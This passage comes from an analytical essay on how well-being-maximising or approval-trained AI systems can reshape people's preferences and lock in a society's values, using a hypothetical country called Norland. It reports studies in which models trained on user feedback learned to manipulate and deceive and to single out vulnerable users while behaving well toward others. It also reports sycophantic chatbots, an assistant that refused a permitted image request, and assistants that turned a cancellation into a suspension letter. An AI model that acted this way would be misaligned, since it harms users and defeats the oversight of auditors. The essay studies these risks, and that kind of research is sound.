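H(r₁ − r₀) − C

and this is positive once H is greater than C/(r₁ − r₀). If lessons about plastic trees cost Norland 5 points of well-being and then add 0.25 points a year, they pay off after twenty years. Even if people hate the lessons ten times as much, the AI will still favour them if it plans two centuries ahead.

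A short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, so Bob is safe from an AI that plans only two steps ahead. It also gives the AI less reason to change people's tastes slowly for a later reward. But it doesn't prevent influence that raises the score immediately and does harm later. Clickbait, for example, gets a high score when the user clicks, then leaves the user disillusioned with everything the system recommends. An AI that plans only for the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead can take the later loss into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

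Lengthening the AI's planning horizon to stop clickbait may let it discover how to make users addicted, and there may be no horizon that avoids both. In one process that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

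If Norland's AI planned one year at a time, it would have no reason to run a twenty-year campaign for plastic trees. But it would also have no reason to build nursery schools, and it would still make the September payment.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to tell an AI whose scores to maximise when preferences can change.

| Objective | What it scores | Why it is attractive | How it fails |
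|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by the person's preferences at that step | The person living through a moment seems the right judge of it | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step, by the person's preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Only the last preferences count, so the AI gains most by shaping them |
| Initial reward | Every step, by the preferences at the start | It seems to give the AI no reason to change them | It can lock people into old preferences, or make them miserable by fulfilling those |
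| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI | People can develop in their own way | The AI can't help people improve on that development, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each step, by current preferences, but only for policies that leave the development of preferences unchanged | It rules out influence | It may leave the AI almost nothing to do |
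| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by current preferences | The AI can't plan to profit from changing anybody | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one set of preferences chosen as correct | It works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push people away from the chosen preferences |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as high as inaction | No version of the person is worse off | Often only inaction qualifies |

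The last objective combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". Among the unambiguously desirable policies, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

The real-time objective is close to Heathwood's rule of counting only the desires a person has at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems implicitly follow this objective when they maximise clicks over a long period. Standard methods of training chatbots on human ratings are closer to the final-reward objective, because the rater judges an answer after reading it. The chatbot can score well by flattering the rater or sounding more authoritative than it should. The privileged objective covers proposals to follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Pettigrew's weighted sum of selves would combine several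 of these objectives, and an AI could gain by influencing any self with a large enough weight.

The cases of Bob and Parfit show how hard it is to find an objective that works in general. The real-time and final-reward objectives make Bob a conspiracy theorist. The initial, natural-shifts and myopic objectives leave him alone, but they push Parfit into the life of a poet, because he wants it at the start, and keep him in it after he comes to hate it. The privileged objective gets both cases right only if somebody picks the right preferences in each. Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone without such a choice, but they do so by having the AI do nothing, and they also leave Diana on her couch.

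ParetoUD seems the best of the eight for decisions that could change people deeply, because mistakes under it usually lead the AI to miss an improvement rather than manipulate someone. It would still let Norland's AI supply clean water, which people want whatever else they come to value. But it is too strict for most of a national budget. Some possible Norlander will prefer inaction to closing a village school to fund a railway, so the AI would have to leave nearly every such decision to parliament.

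### Why retraining may not undo influence

Designers could interview people about their preferences every year and retrain the AI on the answers. Suppose an advertiser, or an earlier version of the AI, has made Bob a conspiracy theorist. At the next interview, he rates conspiracy theories 100 and their absence −100. The retrained AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest before the following interview, it draws him back in.

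The poet fares better, because once he hates writing poems he says so, and the retrained AI lets him stop. Retraining therefore helps when people dislike how the AI has changed them, but not if the AI has also altered what they think of the change. But an AI that maximises approval will favour influence that people approve of afterwards.

Norland could get into this loop through its weights. After ten years of lessons, citizens tell the statistics office that real forests matter less to them. The office lowers the weight on forests, as it should if it wants to follow people's values, and the AI then has even less reason to keep the remaining forests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed regularly updating the objective, but they assumed that the robot doesn't interfere with the updates. Here the AI interferes by changing the values of the people who answer the survey, even though it doesn't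 tamper with the survey itself.

### Evidence that AI systems shift preferences

Flattery is the best-studied way AI systems change what people want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. People in the AI groups talked to their assigned AI every other day for three weeks about matters such as relationships and habits. Afterwards, users of the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

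The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Users of the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by humans than by the AI, but for users of the agreeable AI the gap was only 0.13 points. The agreeable AI seems to have made people want more from their friends, the opposite of what happened to the fox. If Norland's AI ran such a chatbot, satisfaction with public services might rise while satisfaction with friends fell.

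The effect is small, and the measure was exploratory. Ruan and colleagues also point out that the trial mainly compares the agreeable AI with the neutral one rather than with no AI, so it is better evidence about flattery than about AI use in general.

In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. More of them said it understood them best than said it gave the most objective advice. A company that trained its AI on such choices would train it to flatter. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar conflict when people imagined themselves in a quarrel. A flattering AI raised their ratings of how right they were by about 2.1 points and their wish to use the AI again by 0.8, but lowered their willingness to repair the relationship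 by 1.3.

People can also come to prefer an AI they didn't choose. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had originally wanted it. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

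Some of this may be ordinary learning. A person who expects a chatbot to be useless and finds it fairly helpful has a good reason to use it again, just as someone who tries durian may discover that they like it. Carroll and colleagues' θ includes both beliefs and preferences, so it doesn't distinguish this kind of learning from a change in preferences. But even someone who uses a chatbot more because they have correctly learned that it is helpful can end up with fewer friends.

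Persuasion can change moral judgements too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to change some of the ratings. The average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for stricter standards, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed almost the same.

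The chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, raising low ratings and lowering high ones. Extreme ratings tend to drift back to the middle anyway when people answer twice. This drift wouldn't show up in the neutral conversations, because they mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but with so few people, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

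Conversation without any attempt at persuasion seems to have a less lasting effect on people's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that using a language model as a thinking partner shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, even though nobody had mentioned values. The shift was about as large as those from deliberate attempts to change values, but it had receded by the next task. Even a brief shift would matter if Norland's statistics office used a chatbot to ask citizens about their values, because the interview itself could affect the weights.

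In these experiments, researchers decided how the AI would behave. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested whether training alone would produce manipulation by training language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well towards everyone else. Such targeting is hard to discover. If 2% of Norlanders were vulnerable, an auditor who read 50 random conversations, each with a different person, would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable person.

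Given these studies, an AI trained on people's approval would probably find ways to change what they approve of. The studies are weaker evidence of how far the change could go. Twenty-eight days is short compared with the decades over which Norland's AI would set budgets, and Ruan and colleagues note that few studies estimate the causal effect of chatbots on flourishing.

### A budget for influence

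Since no AI that people use daily can avoid influencing them, Kanwal and Tran propose to limit how much it may do so. They compare people's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The AI must keep Δ(t) at or below a maximum δ at all times, and keep the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period at or below a budget B.

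Suppose the average Norlander would give living near family a weight of 0.60 under the baseline, and parliament sets δ at 0.02 and B at 0.10. If the AI's railways lower the weight to 0.59 in the first year and it stays there, the gap is 0.01 every year, and the AI uses up its budget in ten years even though it changed people only once. Because the sum counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is, a lasting change uses more of the budget than a brief one of the same size. That seems right for manipulation, but it also penalises good schools, whose influence should last.

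When applied to a national average, the formula would also miss the AI's influence if its effects on different people cancelled out. If the AI made half the country more attached to family and the other half less attached by the same amount, the average would stay at 0.60 and Δ would be zero.

Kanwal and Tran also limit the kinds of change an AI may cause. First, the AI shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which would give him false beliefs, but allows nudging Diana to exercise, which doesn't give her any. It may also rule out a campaign that hides what forests are like, but not one that gives children happy memories of plastic trees. Second, people shouldn't regret the result too much when they judge it by their final preferences. This limit has the same weakness as the final-reward objective,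 because Bob wouldn't regret the change once he believed the conspiracy theories.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly where people's preferences already reflect harm, such as discrimination or addiction. In the case Nussbaum described, a strict influence budget would have counted against the programme that taught the women about clean water, and it would have protected the preferences they had formed without it.

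### A moral AI that makes selfishness pay

An AI can also change which preferences are common in a society without changing any individual's preferences. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who meet at random and can each cooperate or cheat. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Some people are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who get additional satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation and so prefer to cooperate if they expect the other person to. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

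Without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. With AI, everyone can choose between a moral AI that always cooperates on its user's behalf and an unconstrained one, and each person can see which AI the other is using. Conditional cooperators start to use the moral AI once they make up more than a sixth of the population, because using it proves to other conditional cooperators that they will cooperate.

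Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. By the model's formulas, 70% of them use the moral AI. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.31 on average, not counting their extra satisfaction, and selfish people earn 2.12. Both groups earn more than the 1 that everyone would earn without AI, so a national well-being score would probably rise.

But selfish people gain more, because they can cheat anyone whose AI can't cheat back. Ao and Wu assume that types that earn more become more common, for instance because people imitate success. The share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% towards one sixth, at which point nobody uses the moral AI and everyone earns 1 again. Norland's citizens would then earn what they did at the start, but fewer of them would be willing to cooperate. A check for manipulation would miss this change, though an influence budget measured against a world without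 AI would register it.

People can protect themselves if they are allowed to refuse to deal with users of the unconstrained AI. Everyone, including selfish people, might then use the moral AI, and both types would earn 3. But this is only one possible outcome, and others still favour the selfish. The model also assumes that preferences spread according to earnings alone, which leaves out parents and teachers who encourage children to cooperate even when it earns them less. The model is therefore better evidence that such erosion is possible than that it is likely.

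### What would people want without AI?

Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, and several of their objectives, rely on a comparison with what people would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Kanwal and Tran's budget needs a baseline too. But it isn't always clear what doing nothing would mean, since a recommendation system, for example, has to show the user something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Norland's AI has to adopt some budget, and even keeping last year's would shape what people want.

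It is even harder to find people whom AI hasn't influenced. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of adults in the United States and over half in Britain reported using AI every day. If Norland is similar, its statistics office has four obvious baselines, and each has a serious flaw.

A survey from before AI became common could serve as a baseline for measuring how much citizens' values have changed. But comparing current values with that baseline would count every change since then as an effect of AI, including changes caused by becoming a parent, living through a war or hearing better arguments. Requiring the AI to satisfy the preferences in that survey would also tie citizens to the values of about 2020.

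The office could compare people who use AI with people who don't. Non-users are probably older and more suspicious of technology, so the two groups would differ even if AI had no effect. Non-users are also exposed to AI indirectly, through friends who use it and, in Norland, through the budget.

A third baseline is last year's preferences, which the office already has. Using it would catch sudden changes but miss slow ones. If the AI is allowed to shift the weight on family by up to 0.02 each year, it can reduce the weight from 0.60 to zero in thirty years without breaking the rule.

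Finally, the office could compare two AI systems, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with flattering and neutral ones. This would clearly measure the difference between them but miss any change that both cause. In *Tailored to you*, several effects grew from one session to the next by similar amounts in all experimental groups, so comparing the groups would have missed them.

Norland could learn more by running its own experiments. Parliament could let the AI set local budgets in a hundred districts chosen at random, let elected councils set them in another hundred, and ask residents of both about their values every year for a decade. The comparison would show how the budget AI was changing residents' values, and parliament could act on that. It wouldn't show what people would want in a world without AI, because residents of all the districts would still use chatbots and watch the same films.

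## How an AI could hold a society to its earlier values

Norland's experiment could also show that values had changed less in the AI's districts than in the others. An AI that learned in 2026 what citizens wanted, and kept supplying it, would give them fewer chances to discover other things they might want. Researchers have modelled how AI could slow changes in a whole society's values without anyone intending it. Some argue that more advanced AI could preserve a set of values far longer than any human institution has.

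### Assistants that remember who people were

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled a society in which everybody has a personal AI assistant. They represent a person's values as a point in a space with many dimensions, one of which might be how much the person cares about living near family. The person's surroundings reward some values more than others, and people gradually learn which. Neighbours pull each other's values towards their average. The assistant builds an estimate of the person's values from past conversations, and its advice pulls the person back towards that estimate.

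Leaving out the neighbours and some small random changes, two equations describe each step:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

V(t+1) = V(t) + w[E(t) − V(t)] + α[M(t) − V(t)]

V is the person's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the values that would serve the person best in the current surroundings. λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, w is how fast people learn from their surroundings, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls. If λ is 0.1, the assistant closes a tenth of the gap between its picture and the person's values at each step.

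Suppose the surroundings change at a constant speed v. After a while V and M move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The assistant's picture moves at speed v only if it trails the person by v/λ, so the assistant pulls the person back by αv/λ at every step. The surroundings have to make up for this pull as well as move the person forward by v, which they do only if the person is far enough behind:

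lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

Tomašev and colleagues' default settings are λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. With these settings, the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no pull, 0.08 if α is 0.1, and 0.24 if α is 0.5. In the model, a person at distance d from the best values has a well-being score of e^(−2d²), so a lag of 0.08 lowers the score by about 1% and a lag of 0.24 lowers it by about 11%.

People in this model have little reason to suspect their assistants. However strong the pull, the assistant's picture of a person's values is only v/λ = 0.02 behind their current values, because the assistant has kept those values close to its picture. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it fits them, not by how well either of them fits the world. If Norlanders were surveyed, they would overwhelmingly say that their assistants understood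 them.

### A measure that never updates

Norland's budget AI can take the assistant's place in the equations, with the weights in its score as the picture of citizens' values. Suppose parliament fixes the 2026 weights for good. M then never moves, λ is zero, and there is no steady lag, because the formula divides by zero. Citizens' values end up somewhere between the old weights and the moving surroundings, and advance at a speed of only

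w/(w + α) × v

With w at 0.05 and α at 0.1, the citizens move at a third of the speed of the surroundings. After 1,000 steps the surroundings have moved by 2 and the citizens by about 0.66. The gap is 1.34 instead of 0.08, and it grows without limit if the surroundings keep moving in the same direction.

Mixing new weights with the old ones doesn't prevent this. In an appendix, Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of values, written by the AI's developer, which pulls on M alongside the person's own values. If the two pull equally hard, with the numbers above, people advance at half the speed of their surroundings, so the gap still grows without limit. The fixed values also make people more alike. Two groups whose surroundings favour +1 and −1 would end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never met.

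In the model, people use a personal assistant less as its picture of them becomes less accurate. Citizens who had moved 0.66 away from that picture would use the assistant only about 11% of the time. Norlanders can't respond this way to their national budget, because they can't stop using it.

### Sudden changes

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated shocks, such as a new technology that makes old habits useless. They moved the best values of 1,000 people by 0.8 and counted the steps until average well-being returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer when the assistants pulled harder, and longest when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a separate run with a shock of 1.5, people whose assistants pulled weakly (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, but those whose assistants pulled strongly (α = 0.5) were still far from the new best values, and still using their assistants heavily,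 when the run ended 120 steps after the shock.

This second population adjusts slowly but isn't locked in, although the paper describes it as trapped. The paper's appendix proves that the effect of a single shock always dies out as long as the assistants keep learning. By the two equations, people close half the gap in about 14 steps without AI influence, 25 steps if α is 0.1 and 80 steps if α is 0.5. After 120 steps, the strongly influenced population would still have more than a third of the gap to close. If the weights were frozen and α were 0.1, two thirds of the gap would remain forever.

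The institutions that make up part of people's surroundings also respond to what people value. When Tomašev and colleagues add this to the model, the surroundings change more slowly too. If institutions adapt to citizens as fast as citizens adapt to them, the surroundings change at half their original speed without AI influence, a third if α is 0.1, and a seventh if α is 0.5. At α = 0.5, the lag shrinks from 0.24 to about 0.03 because people's slow adaptation now slows their surroundings. Norland's statistics office could therefore find that citizens were well adapted to their society and miss that both had almost stopped changing.

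### What the model takes for granted

In this model, people's surroundings determine which values are best, so adapting to those surroundings is good by definition. Suppose life in Norland came to reward people for informing on their neighbours. The model would assign the highest well-being to those who learned to do this fastest, and would treat an assistant as harmful if it reminded them of their older values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the erosion of human rights protections as an example. Their equations show how an AI with a memory can slow change, but the conclusion that slower change makes people worse off follows from their definition of well-being.

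The proposed remedy has the same weakness. It would weaken the assistant's pull and speed up its learning whenever a person's values are far from the best ones for the surroundings, so somebody would have to know or estimate those best values. The model also has no births or deaths, so it leaves out the replacement of one generation by another, which Inglehart thought was the main way values change.

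There is some evidence that existing AI assistants adapt slowly when people's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a 13-week study of 160 people who rated their preferences before and after a planned life event. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, though some of that may be noise. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models and found that current memory systems can't reliably track a user's changing preferences. In *TEPA* (2026), an agent whose memory only added entries succeeded 13.8% of the time after a user's preferences had fully reversed, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. An agent that could revoke old entries did about as well as the one with no memory.

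Some assistants also act on an outdated picture of what the user wants. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public complaints, including one about an assistant that refused to make another image because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. In Yang's experiment with 360 people, some assistants that were told to cancel wrote a letter that only asked for a suspension. Of the people who received this letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who said they still intended to cancel.

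These studies make a low λ plausible, but they don't measure α, because Yang's assistants changed people's behavior and not necessarily their values. Teng and colleagues' persuading chatbot did change people's values, and people may not have noticed, since they rated it no more convincing than the neutral one. But none of these experiments shows an assistant moving people back toward their own earlier values, so only the model supports this part of the argument.

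### Counting the same evidence twice

In the Google DeepMind model, each assistant learns from one person. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a single AI that learns from everybody while they learn from it.

In their mathematical model, all the users want to know the same number, such as the share of patients a medicine cures. At each step, every user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. Users tell the AI their current estimate and how confident they are, and the AI combines these reports and announces the result. The users then combine the announcement with their own measurements, as if the AI were an independent source. But the AI's estimate already includes theirs, so they count the same evidence twice. They report more confidence at the next step, and the AI passes that confidence on to everyone.

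Let n be the number of users, p how much the AI trusts each of them, and q how much each user trusts the AI. Trust of 1 means taking a report at face value, and trust of 0 means ignoring it. If every user becomes more confident by one unit, the AI's confidence rises by np, and npq comes back to each user. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the right number if

npq > 1

and that everyone eventually finds it if npq is 1 or less. With 100 users and one AI, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to pass the threshold. If trust is 0.2 both ways, each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by four, while new measurements keep arriving at the same steady rate. The accidental errors in the first measurements soon outweigh everything that people learn later, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer.

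In a country of five million, trust of less than 0.05% in each direction would pass the threshold. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger crowd. The AI could also be designed to treat all the users' reports together as no better evidence than one typical report. In that case p is 1/n and npq equals q, so lock-in happens only if people trust the AI's judgement more than their own. The danger therefore depends less on the number of users than on whether the AI mistakes repeated opinions for independent observations.

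The researchers also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. It played 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary, which the 100 people then used to revise their views. On all four topics, the group moved close to one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new facts from outside, and a language model told to trust an authority may give in more easily than a person would.

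Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's models over a year. Variety fell over the year among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among those talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

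This is weak evidence for the loop. A new version may change which tasks people use it for, even if it has learned nothing from them, and the logs record only what people wrote about, which may differ from what they believed. Qiu and colleagues call their findings preliminary and want randomised experiments.

### From facts to values

The mathematical model concerns a question that has a right answer. The question of how much Norland should care about villages may not have one, and even if it does, nobody can measure it the way they can measure a cure rate. So the conclusion that the group locks in a *false* belief doesn't directly apply to Norland.

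An AI could hold a society to its earlier values by counting the same opinion twice. Suppose a Norlander slightly prefers villages to railways and asks an assistant, which replies that most thoughtful people value village life. She becomes surer of her view and says so in the October survey. The office then raises the weight on villages, and the assistant reads about the new weight. The survey now shows a stronger preference, though nobody has learned anything about living in a village. People do keep getting something like new evidence from their own lives, such as whether a village makes them lonely. Whether this outweighs the double counting depends on how much they trust their own experience compared with what the AI tells them.

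The loop also requires everyone to share one AI, or several that learn from the same people. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes what may happen otherwise. It draws on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback, with 90% representing Republicans for one copy and 90% representing Democrats for the other. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. In a simulation where people keep choosing models and models keep learning from their users, the models drift further apart. A society like this would split into groups with separate loops instead of keeping one set of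 old values.

In a test with one small model, giving both copies feedback from the whole population cut their disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. But pooling feedback also puts everyone in the same loop. Norland's budget AI uses one set of weights for the whole country, so it pools feedback by design, and the single loop is the more relevant danger there.

### Goals that outlast their founders

The loops described so far depend on people who keep using the AI and could, in principle, change their minds. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, could hold a society to a goal even if people no longer shared it. They think AGI would make it technically possible to perfectly preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would competently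 pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Storing the goal is the easiest step, and computers already do it. Suppose Norland keeps eleven copies of its weights, each with a 1% chance of damage in a given year, and every year restores the damaged copies to match the majority. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing the majority in any one year is about one in two billion. But the goal must also apply to situations the founders never imagined. A list of weights doesn't define "living near family" for people who spend most of their time in virtual worlds, so Norland would also need to store something that can judge new cases as the founders would have. An AI might do this, and because software can be copied exactly, people could restore it from a backup whenever its judgement seemed to drift. Nobody has shown that an AI would keep judging new cases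 as its founders would have for centuries.

The AI must then act on the goal, learning about a changing world without changing what it aims for. In the last step, enforcement, institutions run by AI would have to stop citizens from rewriting the goal and stop rivals from defeating the institutions. Both steps are also conjecture. The philosopher William MacAskill, who makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), suggests that one value system could become dominant worldwide, with no competitors left to displace it.

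The economist Robin Hanson disputes much of this in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal, and software rots even though it doesn't die. He also argues that immortality doesn't lead to domination, because it is easy to imagine many immortal powers competing with each other. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument needs a single AI to improve itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He expects that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years.

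Firms and nations change partly because new people keep replacing the old ones. An AI restored from a backup would avoid that, so the comparison with them is a weaker objection than software rot. An old program usually fails because everything around it has changed, even though its own code is the same. An AI that never changed would become incompetent in the same way, and one that kept learning might change its goals. To stay competent without changing its goals, an AI would have to keep them separate from its knowledge, and Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that AGI would have this separation.

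Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he describes his own discussion as "pretty hand-wavy". In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) says it is contentious to claim, as MacAskill does, that societies are easy to shape early on and rigid later.

Hanson also warns that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill wants humanity to debate its values for a long time before doing anything irreversible, and would limit competition between countries in the meantime. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce this could impose its own values, and that values would probably converge much faster under it than under open competition.

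Most of the disagreement about whether a society could be held to its values for millions of years doesn't matter for Norland. Holding a country to its 2026 values for a century requires only a law that nobody can amend and an administration that applies it, without any AI having to defeat rivals. Constitutions and religious foundations have done something similar, but officials can quietly reinterpret an outdated rule, whereas an AI that maximised the 2026 score would keep to it.

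## Is it wrong to fix values that later generations would reject?

Suppose Norland's parliament passes a law of this kind in 2026. The budget AI must maximise the well-being score with its present list of dimensions and its present weights, and no later parliament may change either. The main argument against the law has three premises:

1. The conception of well-being behind the score probably contains serious errors.
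2. Later Norlanders could find and correct some of them.
3. A fixed score would stop them from acting on what they found.

Later Norlanders would then have to live with mistakes they could otherwise have corrected. This is a strong reason against the law unless keeping the score fixed has some benefit that makes up for it. The third premise is true almost by definition if nobody may amend the law, so the argument depends on the other two.

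### A score written in 1800

Suppose the king of Norland had ordered such a score in 1800, and a machine had maximised it ever since. A committee of bishops, landowners and officials would have written it. They would probably have counted only men with land or an office, assuming that wives, children and servants did well if the head of the household did. Norway's real constitution of 1814 was liberal for its time, yet it gave the vote only to men, mostly officials, farmers and owners of town property. It also banned Jews from the country until 1851.

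The committee's list might have included these items.

| Item on the list of 1800 | What the AI would do about it today |
|---|---|
| Grain in store | Protect the country from famine |
| Children who live past the age of five | Pay for vaccines and midwives |
| Attendance at the state church | Fine people who stay at home on Sundays |
| Orderly households | Make divorce impossible and return runaway servants to their masters |

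The list would omit girls' schooling and loneliness. It would also omit pain during surgery, which doctors could do little about before the 1840s. The AI would spend money on these only where that helped something on the list. The first two items on the list, food and children's survival, are still good goals because people with very different ideas of a good life want both.

In *The Interests of Posterity in the Constitutional Scheme* (1990), the American law professor R. George Wright imagines a medieval society that discovers how to guarantee that its culture and well-being will never decline, but only if they never improve either. We would surely advise the medievals against it, although Wright points out that later generations would in one sense have no complaint, since they would be exactly as well off as everyone before them. Norland's score of 1800 could turn out worse, because Norland's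 servants could become more miserable while the score rose, whereas Wright's medievals at least keep their real level of well-being.

### How likely are serious errors?

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) gives two reasons to think that today's societies are doing something terrible without knowing it. The first is that nearly all other societies have done so. Many people who took part in slavery, conquest or torture sincerely believed they were acting well. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks that if a generation ever makes no serious moral mistakes, its parents will probably have made very few. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so his generation is unlikely to be the one that makes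 none.

His second reason is that there are so many ways to be wrong. Suppose we are 95% sure of each of 15 independent judgements, for example that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe, or that our neglect of the world's poor is not one. The chance that all 15 are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Some possible mistakes exclude each other, since a country can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the chance of having made none would fall to 25%. Williams doesn't discuss the possibility that mistakes share a cause, such as a narrow view of who counts. If making one mistake always meant making all 15, the chance of having made none would be 95%.

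Norland can do the same calculation for its score. If the score has 31 dimensions, like the UN experts' dashboard, and parliament is 98% sure that each one belongs there with roughly the right weight, the chance that it is right about all 31 is about 53%, assuming the judgments are independent. This figure doesn't account for anything the list leaves out.

Williams has in mind catastrophes on the scale of a million victims a year, and a slightly wrong weight on leisure is hardly one of those. His argument therefore supports the first premise best where the score determines whose well-being counts. Norland's score, for example, gives pigs a weight of zero. Williams suggests that if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, then the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year in the United States is a catastrophe.

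*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025, with Fin Moorhouse) argues that a society can also miss most of the value it could have achieved, even if it has no obvious victims. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with peace, an unspoilt Earth and very little animal suffering. A single mistake about well-being could still ruin such a future. If an objective list theory is true, people would lose almost everything of value by filling the future with "happiness machines" in permanent bliss. They would waste enormous resources on friendship, effort and art if only pleasant experience counts.

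MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors. With ten factors, a society that gets 90% of the way on each achieves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the possible value. A society that gets nine completely right but gets 10% of the way on the last achieves 10%.

Multiplying is the more doubtful part of their case, because it assumes that failure on one factor spoils success on all the others. Someone who thinks a world with superb medicine and dull art is still mostly good would add the factors instead. The two philosophers admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, are worse than a 60% chance of a near-perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction.

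The argument against fixing Norland's score rests on a weaker claim, that some errors are serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer simpler evidence for this claim. Religious conservatives, opponents of abortion, environmentalists and socialists all think the present world is deeply flawed, each for a different reason. They can't all be right about everything, but if any group is right about its main complaint, a score based on today's conventional views contains a serious error.

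### Progress or drift?

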